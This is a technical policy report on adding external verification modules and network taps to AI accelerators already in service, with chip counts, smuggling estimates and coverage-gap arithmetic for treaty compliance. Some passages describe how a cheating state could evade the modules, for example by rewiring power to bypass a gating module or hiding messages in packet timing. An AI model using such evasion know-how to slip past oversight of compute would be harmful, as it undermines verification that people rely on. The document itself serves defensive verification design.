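# Retrofitting external verification modules onto AI accelerators already in service

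## Deployed accelerators and what an added module can do to them

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Examples include the H100, which the American company NVIDIA announced in 2022, and the Ascend 910 series from the Chinese company Huawei. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call accelerators a natural place to check what AI developers are doing, because frontier AI needs large numbers of them and their supply chain is highly concentrated. States that agreed to limit AI development could use the chips to check on one another. In such an agreement, the prover is the party whose chips are checked, and the verifier is the party checking them. If two rival states checked each other, each would be both prover and verifier.

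The accelerators now in data centers are legacy chips, meaning their makers gave them no feature that lets an outside verification device check or restrict them. A retrofit would add an external module, a separate device that observes or restricts the chip. The alternative is to design the feature in from the start. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sketches such a design, in which a small secure processor sits between the accelerator and everything else, reads all the data going in and out, and blocks or encrypts it as the agreed rules require. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips, and an attempt to open it wipes their secret keys and permanently disables the accelerator.

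Petrie and Aarne estimate that once a manufacturer starts work on building a feature into new chips, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years for those chips to displace chips without it in frontier development. They think retrofits or firmware updates could reach data centers in two to four years, if integration proves straightforward. How much a retrofit can do in the meantime depends first on how existing machines are built.

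### Inside an eight-chip H100 server

NVIDIA's own eight-accelerator server, the DGX H100, is 14 inches high and weighs up to 130 kg. It contains eight H100 dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Each die measures 814 square millimeters and holds 80 billion transistors, according to NVIDIA (2022). The server version uses 132 of the die's 144 processing blocks, which are called streaming multiprocessors. Five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to each die hold a total of 80 GB. A verifier would most like to see the contents of this memory, because it holds the model's weights and the intermediate results of the chip's computations.

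The die and memory sit on a small module board, in a format NVIDIA calls SXM. Eight of these boards plug into one large baseboard, where four switch chips connect all eight accelerators through NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between chips.

The accelerators depend on a conventional computer in the same box. Its two Intel Xeon host processors, with 2 TB of memory, load the programs and send work to the accelerators over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. Eight network cards, one for each accelerator, carry traffic to other servers, and two more cards handle storage and management. Engineers call traffic between machines inside a data center east-west, and traffic with the outside world north-south. One Cisco accelerator server, for example, has eight card slots for east-west traffic and five for north-south.

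The server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer with its own network port. Technicians use it remotely to switch the power on and off, update firmware and read temperatures. It stays available even when too few power supplies are working for the rest of the machine to start. That makes the BMC an obvious part to replace with a verification device, and just as obvious a target for anyone who wants to interfere with such a device.

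The DGX H100 has six 3.3 kW power supplies and can draw up to 10.2 kW. Its fans move about 31 cubic meters of air a minute. Other manufacturers cool the same chips with liquid, which adds parts that a technician must remove to reach the baseboard. In Lenovo's *Install the H100 GPU baseboard*, a technician who has fitted the baseboard must reinstall three cold-plate modules, the power complex, the processor complex and the fan cage, and reconnect the cables. Network cards and power supplies are easier to reach, and NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Service Manual* treats both as replaceable parts. Adding a module at a network card or power supply is therefore a maintenance job, but adding one at the baseboard means taking most of the machine apart, which a large data center would have to do thousands of times.

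### What the data rates allow

The links in an H100 server carry data at very different speeds. NVIDIA announced 3 TB per second between the die and memory in 2022, and its current specification table lists 3.35 TB. NVLink carries 900 GB per second for each chip. PCIe carries 128 GB per second, 64 GB in each direction. A network card rated at 400 gigabits per second, the speed Cisco lists for east-west cards, moves 50 GB per second each way.

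If a verifier installs a module in a PCIe slot to copy the accelerator's memory, the copy takes 1.25 seconds at the full 64 GB per second. Meanwhile, the chip can move more than 4 TB to and from its memory, about fifty times the memory's capacity. Unless the chip pauses, different parts of the copy will show the memory at different moments. Recording all the memory traffic instead would produce about 290 petabytes a day from a single chip, and would still miss work that stays on the die, where a 50 MB cache reduces trips to memory.

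No add-on device can observe everything an accelerator does. It can sample the memory, watch a narrower channel such as the network cables, or measure something indirect such as power draw. A module that checks the chip's work by recomputing it can also cover only part of it. For Blackwell, the generation after the H100, Petrie and Aarne would like a module that can recheck the work of one of the chip's 192 streaming multiprocessors, or about half a percent of the total. That could still be enough if the prover cannot predict which part will be checked.

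### An Ascend server in the same terms

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a server with eight Ascend 910C accelerators, four of Huawei's Kunpeng host processors and seven switch chips. Each accelerator is a package of two dies, and *StrataCL* (2026) lists 64 GB of memory and 1.6 TB per second of memory bandwidth for each die. Huawei calls its fast link the Unified Bus (UB). A separate card, the Qingtian, carries the server's north-south traffic and runs the software that allocates its resources.

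| | DGX H100 | Ascend 910C server |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 8 | 8 (two dies each) |
| Host processors | 2 Intel Xeon | 4 Kunpeng |
| Memory per accelerator | 80 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory data rate per accelerator | 3.35 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s |
| Fast link per accelerator, each way | 450 GB/s (NVLink) | 392 GB/s (UB) |
| Reach of the fast link | 8 chips in one server | 384 chips in 48 servers |
| Scale-out network per accelerator, each way | 50 GB/s | 50 GB/s |

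The figures for a single chip are close, but the fast link reaches further in the CloudMatrix384. In the DGX H100, NVLink traffic stays on the baseboard. In the CloudMatrix384, the same kind of traffic leaves the server for switches in other racks, at about 3.1 TB per second in each direction per server. A verifier would find more of the computation on links outside the server, but would need equipment almost eight times as fast as that needed for the eight east-west cards of an H100 server. The host processors also reach the accelerators through the UB switches, so a module designed for the PCIe path in an H100 server could not be used there unchanged.

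Huawei's publications vary in how much detail they give. The page titled Huawei's *Atlas 800 AI Server* lists the memory, link speeds, PCIe connections, power supplies and number of fan modules for a newer server, the Atlas 650E with eight Ascend 950DT chips (30). Huawei's *Atlas 800 Training Server User Guide (Model 9010) 17* documents each PCIe slot in an older machine. The overview in Huawei's *Atlas 800I A2 Inference Server User Guide 08* (2025) identifies the accelerator only as "Ascend 910", without a variant or a data rate.

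Sources also appear to differ on what counts as one processor. Huawei's documentation page *A200T A3 Box8 SuperPoD/Atlas 800I A3 SuperPoD/Atlas 800T A3 SuperPoD* treats every two processors as one module and puts eight modules in a server, for a total of sixteen processors. The CloudMatrix384 paper would apparently count eight in the same server. An agreement that limits the number of chips would first have to define what counts as one chip.

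### Firmware, secure boot and attestation

Firmware is low-level code, stored on a device, that starts and manages the device. The accelerator, the network cards and the BMC each run their own firmware. Makers protect firmware because whoever controls it controls much of what the hardware will do.

The main protection is secure boot, a check at start-up that refuses firmware without the maker's cryptographic signature. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how it works on the H100, a Hopper-generation chip. Circuits on the die form a "root of trust", which every later check relies on. The chip checks the firmware for NVIDIA's signature at each start, and hardware then prevents changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset. Some devices add rollback protection, which rejects genuine but outdated firmware so that an owner cannot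 return to a release with a known flaw.

With attestation, the chip also produces a signed statement of its identity and the firmware it is running, and a remote verifier can check the signature against the maker's records. The verifier could thus learn that a particular H100 is genuine and runs a particular firmware version, but the statement alone does not show what the chip has been computing.

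The H100 can do all this but is still a legacy chip, because NVIDIA built these features for confidential computing, which protects a cloud customer's data from the company that operates the server. Under a treaty, the operator and the customer may both be the prover, and the outside verifier needs protection from being deceived. In confidential mode, the chip disables its performance counters and limits the BMC to basic health data, which would withhold information from a verifier's module as well as from a spy. Nertney and Mandakolathur also exclude sophisticated physical attacks from what the design defends against, and a state that owns the building can attempt such attacks.

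Huawei's chips also run firmware, but the CloudMatrix384 paper mentions the firmware only as part of the driver software and does not explain how the chip would check it.

### A state that joins and cheats

How strong a module must be depends on who is trying to defeat it. Petrie and Aarne treat a state under treaty verification as a covert adversary, meaning one that has joined the agreement and may cheat, but needs to stay undetected. A state willing to break the agreement openly could expel the inspectors, and no measuring device would be needed to detect that.

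A state that cheats covertly can still be formidable. Petrie and Aarne imagine it using hundreds of specialists working in secret, whereas a company might risk involving only a handful of trusted employees. If the state helps design or build the modules, it could also plant a weakness that only it knows about, such as an enclosure that yields to a certain kind of laser attack.

The need for secrecy limits tampering, because each altered module is another chance for discovery. If a prover has altered 1,000 modules in a fleet of 100,000, inspectors who open 300 at random and always recognize an altered one have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the prover has altered only ten, the chance falls to 3 percent. Random inspection therefore works well against cheating that needs a lot of computing power, but poorly against cheating that needs only a few machines. Petrie and Aarne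 point out that stealing a secret might take a single compromised device, whereas getting around a licensing rule could mean modifying thousands or millions.

The prover also has reasons for distrust. A module with enough access to inspect a workload could be used to steal model weights, and one that can stop a chip could be used to do so in a crisis. Petrie and Aarne raise the possibility of sabotage that slows a rival's research by introducing small errors, without looking like an attack. Neither side would therefore accept a module from the other without examining its design.

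### Observing, proving and gating

A module can have three separate jobs, which proposals often conflate. Observing means measuring things such as power draw or network traffic. Proving means convincing someone who was not there that the measurements are true. To do this, the module needs a secret key to sign its records, protection against tampering, and some assurance that it is measuring the declared accelerator and not a decoy. Ideally, it also reveals only the fact being checked, such as whether a training run stayed under an agreed size. Gating means preventing the accelerator from working unless the module permits it.

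How much protection the hardware needs depends on whether it is used for verification or to enforce promises about future use. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verification, because the verifier only has to detect tampering afterwards. Enforcing promises requires more protection because the prover might decide to break the agreement openly, and the hardware must then disable the accelerator before anyone can bypass the restriction.

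Gating, which makes a chip's operation depend on the module's approval, is the hardest function to add to a legacy chip. When an H100 receives power, it checks and loads NVIDIA's firmware, then runs the programs that the host processor sends it. No step depends on a third device. If a module in a spare slot detects a forbidden workload and sends a refusal, nothing on the chip acts on the signal, and the computation continues as it would if the owner removed the module. The refusal can take effect only if someone adds a dependency that the original design lacks. New firmware could make the chip require the module's approval before it works, a new board could route power or data through the module, or the module could control the chip's surroundings, such as its electricity supply. A DGX H100 starts with as few as three of its six power supplies, so the module would have to control at least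 four to keep the system from starting. The owner could still bypass the module with ordinary power cords unless a seal or a camera revealed the rewiring.

Changing the software on the host processor does not solve the problem. A protected software environment can make workload records hard to fake, but Petrie and Aarne note that it does not stop the developer from running other software that keeps no such records.

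### Retrofits by the help they need from the maker

An agreement might have to cover chips whose maker is unwilling to help or is forbidden to by its government. The possible retrofits are therefore best ordered by how much help they require from the maker.

- Taps on network cables, power meters and tests that challenge a chip to show what its memory holds need little or no help. Outsiders can build and install them if the prover grants access. They observe, and with signed records they can support proof, but they leave the accelerator free to run.
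- Devices inside the server get closer to the data. A module could occupy a PCIe slot, or replace a network card or the BMC. Third parties can make such devices, though they depend on interfaces that the chip's maker documents and keeps open. A replacement network card could also block traffic between servers, which hampers a large training run without stopping any single chip.
- Firmware updates that pair a chip with a module, so that the chip requires the module's answer before it works, need the maker's signature. Secure boot rejects anything else. Network cards and other components may come from different companies, so the designer of the accelerator is not always the one who has to sign.
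- Rebuilt boards and sealed enclosures go furthest into the hardware. An outside firm might seal a complete server by itself, but moving the chips to a new board calls for design details that makers usually keep secret.

Some accelerators will fall outside all four groups because the maker refuses to sign, the owner hides them, or the work costs more than the chips are worth. For those, the parties would instead have to inspect the sites, gather the chips in fewer places, replace them, or switch them off.

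## How many accelerators are in service, where they are and how long they matter

Nobody keeps a public register of AI accelerators. The most detailed counts come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. By its figures, the main chip designers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, including over 10 million in that year. Epoch AI converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a newer chip can count as two or more and an older one as a fraction.

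The total must be much larger now. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The sales listed in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* for the last quarter of 2025 add up to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If sales have kept growing at that rate since then, 2026 will add roughly 33 million, more than all earlier years combined, and bring the total above 50 million.

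### Chips by maker and generation

NVIDIA's chips supply over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest comes from Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips, which those companies design mainly for their own data centers. The table shows Epoch's counts for the main chip types. The counts cover different periods, so adding them would not give a valid total.

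| Accelerator | Units | Period | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 0.9 million | 2022–2023 | 0.3 |
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 (Hopper) | 4.3 million | 2022 to October 2025 | 1 |
| NVIDIA H20 (Hopper, weakened for China) | 1.0 million | 2024 | 0.15 |
| NVIDIA B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 2.5 million | late 2024 to October 2025 | about 2.5 |
| Google TPU v5e | 2.3 million | late 2022 to 2024 | 0.2 |
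| Google TPUs, all types | 0.8 million | July to September 2026 | 2.5 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.4 million | 2024 to early 2026 | 0.7 |
| AMD MI300X | 0.2 million | January to September 2024 | 1.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.6 million | 2024–2025 | 0.35 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.65 million | 2024–2025 | 0.77 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.14 million | 2024–2025 | 0.26 |

The cost of a retrofit depends on the number of chips and servers, but computing power determines what an owner can train. The 2.3 million TPU v5e chips supply only about 450,000 H100-equivalents. One Blackwell chip has about as much computing power as twelve TPU v5e chips, so a program short of technicians would do best to start with the newest machines.

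Epoch estimates how many chips NVIDIA has sold from the company's quarterly data-center computing revenue. It divides that revenue among chip generations using executives' remarks to investors, then divides by an estimated price, between $22,000 and $35,000 for an H100 or H200. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch had estimated about 8 percent more Hopper chips and about 15 percent fewer Blackwell chips.

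Counts of other makers' chips are less certain. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has, so Epoch estimates the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and a price based on the cost of the parts and Broadcom's likely profit margin. Epoch first estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, mostly from the size of Amazon's data centers, but Amazon then announced that it had 1.4 million.

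All of these are counts of deliveries. A new chip can take weeks or months to go into operation, and Epoch does not subtract chips that owners have retired. It assumes a typical life of three to six years, so some of the A100s from 2022 may already be out of service.

### Owners and locations

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the computing power they used, because they rent it from cloud companies. If an agreement required owners to retrofit their accelerators, the duty would therefore fall mostly on a handful of firms, few of which only develop AI.

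American companies also build abroad, so ownership doesn't show where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an estimate, based on customs records, that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch figures quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. That is about 6 percent of the world total, but it leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

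Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch's data to ask how much capacity could escape an agreement. They write that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners Epoch cannot name. Only 15 percent of the 20.2 million are in facilities that Epoch has identified.

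These numbers are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than chips, because Epoch AI counts about 1.25 million Ascend chips from 2024 and 2025 alone, more than the 1.12 million given for all of China. "Traced" is also too strong a word, because Epoch assigns most NVIDIA chips by revenue share. For example, it estimates that Microsoft accounts for 21 percent of NVIDIA's data-center revenue and credits it with a similar share of the chips. That gives a good idea of how much each company owns, but an inspector could not use it to find a particular chip.

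The 15 percent figure is out of date. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the data centers it has mapped held 46 percent of computing power, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Its coverage of China is thin. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which draws on the same data, counts three Chinese sites out of 86. With some exceptions, Epoch also leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, by which time NVIDIA had shipped more than 900,000 H100s. Most of the unmapped chips are probably in ordinary data centers that nobody has tried to hide, and their owners could declare them when an agreement begins.

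Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that remainder as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The bound depends on the accuracy of the ownership data, and smuggling is one reason to doubt those data, because the first buyer of a smuggled chip is not the company that ends up running it.

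### Chips smuggled into China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought in the computing power of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power. It corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips, or some 58,000 servers if each holds eight.

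Epoch estimated the figure in two ways. It first added up alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up most of that total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, appeared to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch discounted them for error, then scaled up to a median of 530,000 by assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, though the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

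Epoch's second approach started from the market inside China. Journalists found between 70 and 100 sellers there in 2024. Epoch multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for how many chips each sells a year, from about 200 to 12,000, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave an estimate of 700,000 chips.

Epoch then averaged the two, with more weight on the first. Epoch acknowledges that averaging two lopsided distributions this way raises the median and narrows the interval, so the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is probably too narrow. Other estimates are similar but offer limited support because they share a method. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, built the original model of the resale market. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch borrowed from it for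 the second half of its estimate.

The smuggled chips are ordinary NVIDIA hardware, but inspectors could not use NVIDIA's sales records to find them, and a retrofit program would need China to declare chips whose import it has never acknowledged. A large share are recent. Epoch thinks Blackwell chips made up about half of what smugglers brought in during 2025.

### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Huawei has passed NVIDIA as China's main supplier of AI computing power, measured by the chips' rated performance, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The number of chips involved is uncertain. Most analysts put 2024 production of the Ascend 910B at 400,000 to 450,000, while the Financial Times reported 200,000.

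The estimates for 2025 are further apart. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, projected 152,000 of the 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C. The investment research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 of the 910C, and the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 for all Ascends. Epoch AI settles on 200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the 910C, close to SemiAnalysis's figures, mainly because SemiAnalysis published the most detail. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, since Huawei had relied on imported memory and on dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

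The highest total is four times the lowest. SemiAnalysis's total is only 15 percent above Bernstein's, but it represents about 40 percent more computing power at Epoch's conversion rates because more of its chips are 910Cs.

There is less information for 2026. Bloomberg reported a plan to double production of Huawei's 910C. Based on Bloomberg's estimate of earlier production, that would mean about 600,000 chips, but Epoch thinks Huawei had already made that many in 2025. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, sold about 110,000 of its main chip in 2025 and is targeting 500,000 accelerators for 2026.

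If a declaration listed 500,000 Ascend chips for 2025, a verifier could not tell from public evidence whether it was accurate or omitted 300,000 chips. For NVIDIA's chips, the company's accounts would reveal a proportionally similar error.

### How long legacy chips matter

Petrie and Aarne estimate that replacing legacy chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. They allow 1 to 4 years for a maker to redesign its chips, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the redesigned chips to displace the old ones in frontier development. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, the old chips would be displaced between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

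The second part looks reasonable given past sales. Epoch AI found that older NVIDIA generations tend to fall below half of the company's cumulative computing power about four years after they are introduced. At today's growth rate, this would happen faster. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and every new chip has the verification feature from some date, the chips sold before that date would make up 40 percent of all computing power after one year, 16 percent after two and 6 percent after three. After Petrie and Aarne's 2.7 to 3.9 years, their share would be between 8 and 3 percent.

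During the redesign, growth adds to the legacy stock instead, because makers are still selling chips without the feature. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a one-year redesign leaves 2.5 times as much legacy computing power as there is today. A four-year redesign leaves 39 times as much, though factories and power supplies probably could not sustain such growth for that long. Starting the redesign early therefore helps more than almost any later measure for chips already sold.

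Petrie and Aarne expect the retrofit to take two to four years to reach data centers. After two years of growth at the current rate, the chips in service today would make up 16 percent of the total. The H100 and H200 have already fallen from about a fifth of the world's computing power at the end of 2025 to perhaps a tenth or less. By the time a module that fits only H100 servers arrived, those servers would provide little of the world's computing power, so designers would do better to work on the machines now being sold.

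Legacy chips may matter for longer than these percentages imply. An agreement to limit AI might also limit chip production, and the legacy share would then fall more slowly. If annual sales stopped growing, the share would be 52 percent after one year, 35 percent after two and 27 percent after three. If production stopped, it would stay at 100 percent until the chips wore out.

The other reason is that a share of the total is the wrong measure for some dangers. It indicates whether a cheat could keep up with the frontier, but not whether the cheat could build a system that the agreement forbids. Building such a system takes a certain amount of computing power, however much everyone else has. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this amount falls as algorithms improve. A cluster that still runs can therefore become more dangerous as it ages.

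### What a coverage gap could train

Suppose a retrofit program misses 50,000 H100s, a little over 1 percent of the 4.3 million H100s and H200s. A program that reached 99 percent of them would miss nearly as many. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that peak. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds.

50,000 × (0.99 × 10¹⁵) × 0.40 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations

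The chip is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which raises the result to 3.1 × 10²⁶. The larger number is probably the better estimate, since Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. The calculation also assumes the chips are in one place, with a network good enough to train a single model. Chips that a program missed would be much less useful if they were scattered across many data centers.

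The largest training run in Epoch AI's figures is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The 50,000 missed chips could match it in about five months using 8-bit arithmetic. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would put the largest current runs near 5 × 10²⁷ operations, and the missed chips would need four years to match one. The largest data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, thirty times the number of missed chips.

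Whether missing 50,000 chips is tolerable depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in several proposals. Two would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ operations. The missed chips would take about ten months to reach that limit in 8-bit arithmetic. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴, which 50,000 chips could exceed in less than a day and about 160 H100s, or twenty servers, could exceed in 90 days.

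## Taps on network links

A prover could easily hide the work of twenty H100 servers among that of thousands, but those twenty must exchange data over cables to train a model together. A network tap is a device that copies or fingerprints this traffic. Most taps need no help from the chipmaker, because the cables between servers follow published standards. The most detailed assessment of taps is Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026. Cankaya finds them cheap and practical where a data center connects to outside networks, but harder to install closer to the accelerators.

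### From packet to commitment

A chatbot's answer to a customer leaves the data center in packets, small units of data whose headers contain the address and other delivery details. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway for this traffic. The gateway sits just inside the point where the operator adds or removes the encryption used on the internet, so the packets passing through it are readable.

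The gateway is an active tap, which receives each packet and sends it on. A passive tap only splits the light in an optical fiber, sending most of it to its destination and the rest to the monitoring equipment. Forwarding adds a delay, but it lets the gateway alter the traffic to remove hidden messages. A prover could hide these in the timing of packets or in header fields that the sender can set freely, so the gateway releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites those fields.

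The gateway then computes a hash of the contents. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, 256 bits long in the version Cankaya suggests. The same data always give the same string, but nobody can recover the data from the string or, in practice, find other data that produce it. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment, a record that fixes what the data were without revealing them. If the gateway hashed 100 megabytes at a time, the verifier would receive a 32-byte hash for each batch, along with a timestamp and a signature that exposes forged or altered records.

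The prover keeps the original data. Weeks or months later, the verifier can pick some of the hashes and demand the data behind them. The prover enters the data into a secure computing facility, which recomputes the hash and then re-runs the declared model to see whether it gives the same answer. The verifier learns the result without reading the customer's conversation.

A hash fails to match if a single bit has changed, so the prover has to store exactly what the tap hashed. Operators don't normally keep packet headers, which is one reason to hash only the contents. Cankaya estimates that keeping the headers too would roughly triple the storage. If messages are short and predictable, a verifier could discover their contents by hashing likely guesses and looking for a match. To prevent this, Cankaya proposes dividing the traffic so that each hash covers too many possible combinations to guess.

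### How each side checks the other's equipment

The verifier's hashing chip reads the prover's traffic, so the prover needs to know that the chip sends out only hashes. Proving that a chip contains no hidden circuits is extremely hard, so Cankaya and colleagues instead put a passive splitter on the fiber that carries the hashes to the verifier. The splitter gives the prover a copy of every bit. The prover has the original data and can compute the same hashes on its own machines to compare with the copy.

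A rigged chip could still leak information by varying when it sends correct hashes. To prevent this, the hashes pass through another device, supplied by the prover, that forwards them at regular times. A splitter after this device returns a copy to the verifier's chip so that the chip can check whether the hashes were changed. Each party then relies only on processors it has chosen. The parts that both must trust are splitters and one-way optical isolators, which contain no logic, so inspectors from both sides can examine them.

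The overwritten header fields need a similar arrangement. Some of them must be unpredictable to keep attackers from hijacking connections, but whoever chose the values could use them to send messages. Each party's device therefore commits to a random number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two, so neither party can control the result. Both can check the outgoing packets to confirm that the gateway used the agreed values.

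The prover might also fear that a gateway supplied by its rival would alter the instructions the prover sends to its own data center. Splitters before and after the gateway would reveal any change.

### Existing taps and the 2026 prototype

Stock exchanges already use much of this equipment. European and American rules require precise records of trading, and traders have strong reasons to hide what they do. Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, has installed dozens of Arista devices to capture and timestamp the traffic of trading firms that keep machines in its data center. Commercial taps for such uses run at up to 400 gigabits per second, and some timestamp traffic to within a fraction of a nanosecond.

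Classified networks provide another precedent. The German company Infodas makes a network card, the SDoT, that Germany, the EU and NATO have approved for information classified up to secret. The card uses a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be configured after manufacture. Infodas configures the FPGA in a secure facility, so that a dishonest chip factory would not know in advance what to sabotage.

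Cankaya takes these cases as evidence that mutually distrustful parties already operate taps successfully. They are better evidence that the hardware works than that rivals would trust the arrangement. An exchange owns the building and the network it monitors, whereas a treaty verifier would have to monitor cables in a building the prover owns. The SDoT has to satisfy only Germany and its allies, not a rival state.

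As of June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had tested the gateway only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. Other researchers had already used reprogrammed network switches to rewrite packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, but in networks where everyone trusted the owner. A small hardware demonstration would need one AI server, one gateway and one server for checking. Cankaya and colleagues expect it to take a few engineers a few months and to cost more in salaries than in parts.

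### The data center edge

In principle, taps on every cable connecting the data center to the outside could be enough on their own, because the owner has to send instructions in and get results out. The taps would record customers' prompts and the model's answers, as well as the training scripts and commands that staff send. A secret computation could still run inside the building, but its results would be hard to take out because the owner would have to explain all outgoing data as the product of declared work.

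Whether edge taps are sufficient depends on data having no other way out, which cameras, inspectors and shielding would have to ensure. It also depends on how much hidden information can pass through the tap itself. Estimates of how much would remain after the gateway has cleaned the traffic differ by a factor of several hundred thousand. The largest uncertainty is whether the verifier can reproduce a model's outputs exactly. If it has to tolerate small deviations, a prover could hide information in them. Cankaya calls the capacity of such hidden channels the most important unknown in deciding whether edge taps are sufficient.

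Taps cost too little for price to be an obstacle. Cankaya estimates their cost at less than 0.01 percent of the facility's cost, starting from a common unit of 32 servers with 256 H100 or H200 accelerators. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published how fast it serves its models on the H800, a variant of the H100. It uses 18 servers to write answers for every 4 that read prompts. In a unit of 32 servers, that ratio gives 6 for reading and 26 for writing. Each writing server produces about 14,800 tokens (the word fragments that language models work with) per second.

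26 × 14,800 ≈ 385,000 tokens per second

A chatbot that streams its answer sends each token in a separate message, along with an identifier, a timestamp and the model's name. Cankaya counts 228 characters in a message that delivers only the word "Hello", and rounds this up to 250 bytes.

385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second ≈ 0.77 gigabits per second

The prompts add only about 2 percent, because each arrives whole. A cheap 10-gigabit network card could handle all the unit's traffic.

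A site with 200,000 accelerators has about 780 such units, which together would send about 600 gigabits per second. Cankaya multiplies this by 100 to allow for traffic that the example leaves out, which gives 60 terabits per second, or 150 links of 400 gigabits each. Each link needs a $5,000 FPGA for the hashing and two $450 transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals.

150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

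xAI's Colossus 1, which has 200,000 accelerators in servers of this type, cost about $9.3 billion. The parts would therefore come to just under 0.01 percent. Almost all of the $885,000 pays for the hundredfold margin. Without it, two FPGAs and four transceivers would be enough, for less than $12,000.

Some of the margin would be useful because, in Cankaya's tests, image generation produced about 300 times as much output per accelerator as plain text, or roughly five times the traffic of the streamed tokens. A site that trained a model jointly with another data center might need far more capacity. The cost estimate excludes design work, installation, spare taps and the physical security that would stop the prover from running a cable around the tap.

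Storage may be the prover's larger burden. At 96 megabytes per second, a unit sends 8.3 terabytes a day, and the whole site sends about 6.5 petabytes. Most of this data is repetitive packaging that compresses well.

Active taps also need to be reliable, because a broken one would cut the machines off from their customers. At $2 per million tokens, the price Cankaya assumes, a day's outage of a unit that generates 385,000 tokens per second would lose about $67,000 in revenue, much more than backup equipment would cost.

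### The storage network

Accelerators load models and training data from separate storage machines and save checkpoints (copies of a model partway through training) to them. Taps on the links to these machines would show which models and datasets a cluster reads and when it saves checkpoints. They could expose a prover that loads an undeclared model, but not one that secretly makes extra use of a declared model.

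Keeping a copy of all the traffic would take at least as much storage as the data center has, so the taps would send only hashes and timestamps, and the prover would keep the data at least until the verifier had finished checking. Because the traffic comes in bursts, several units can share equipment. The storage links of a 256-accelerator unit could carry 25.6 terabits per second, but DeepSeek's published figures suggest that average use is around 6 percent. Cankaya plans for twice that average, about 3 terabits per second, which would require the prover to avoid loading models on every unit at the same time.

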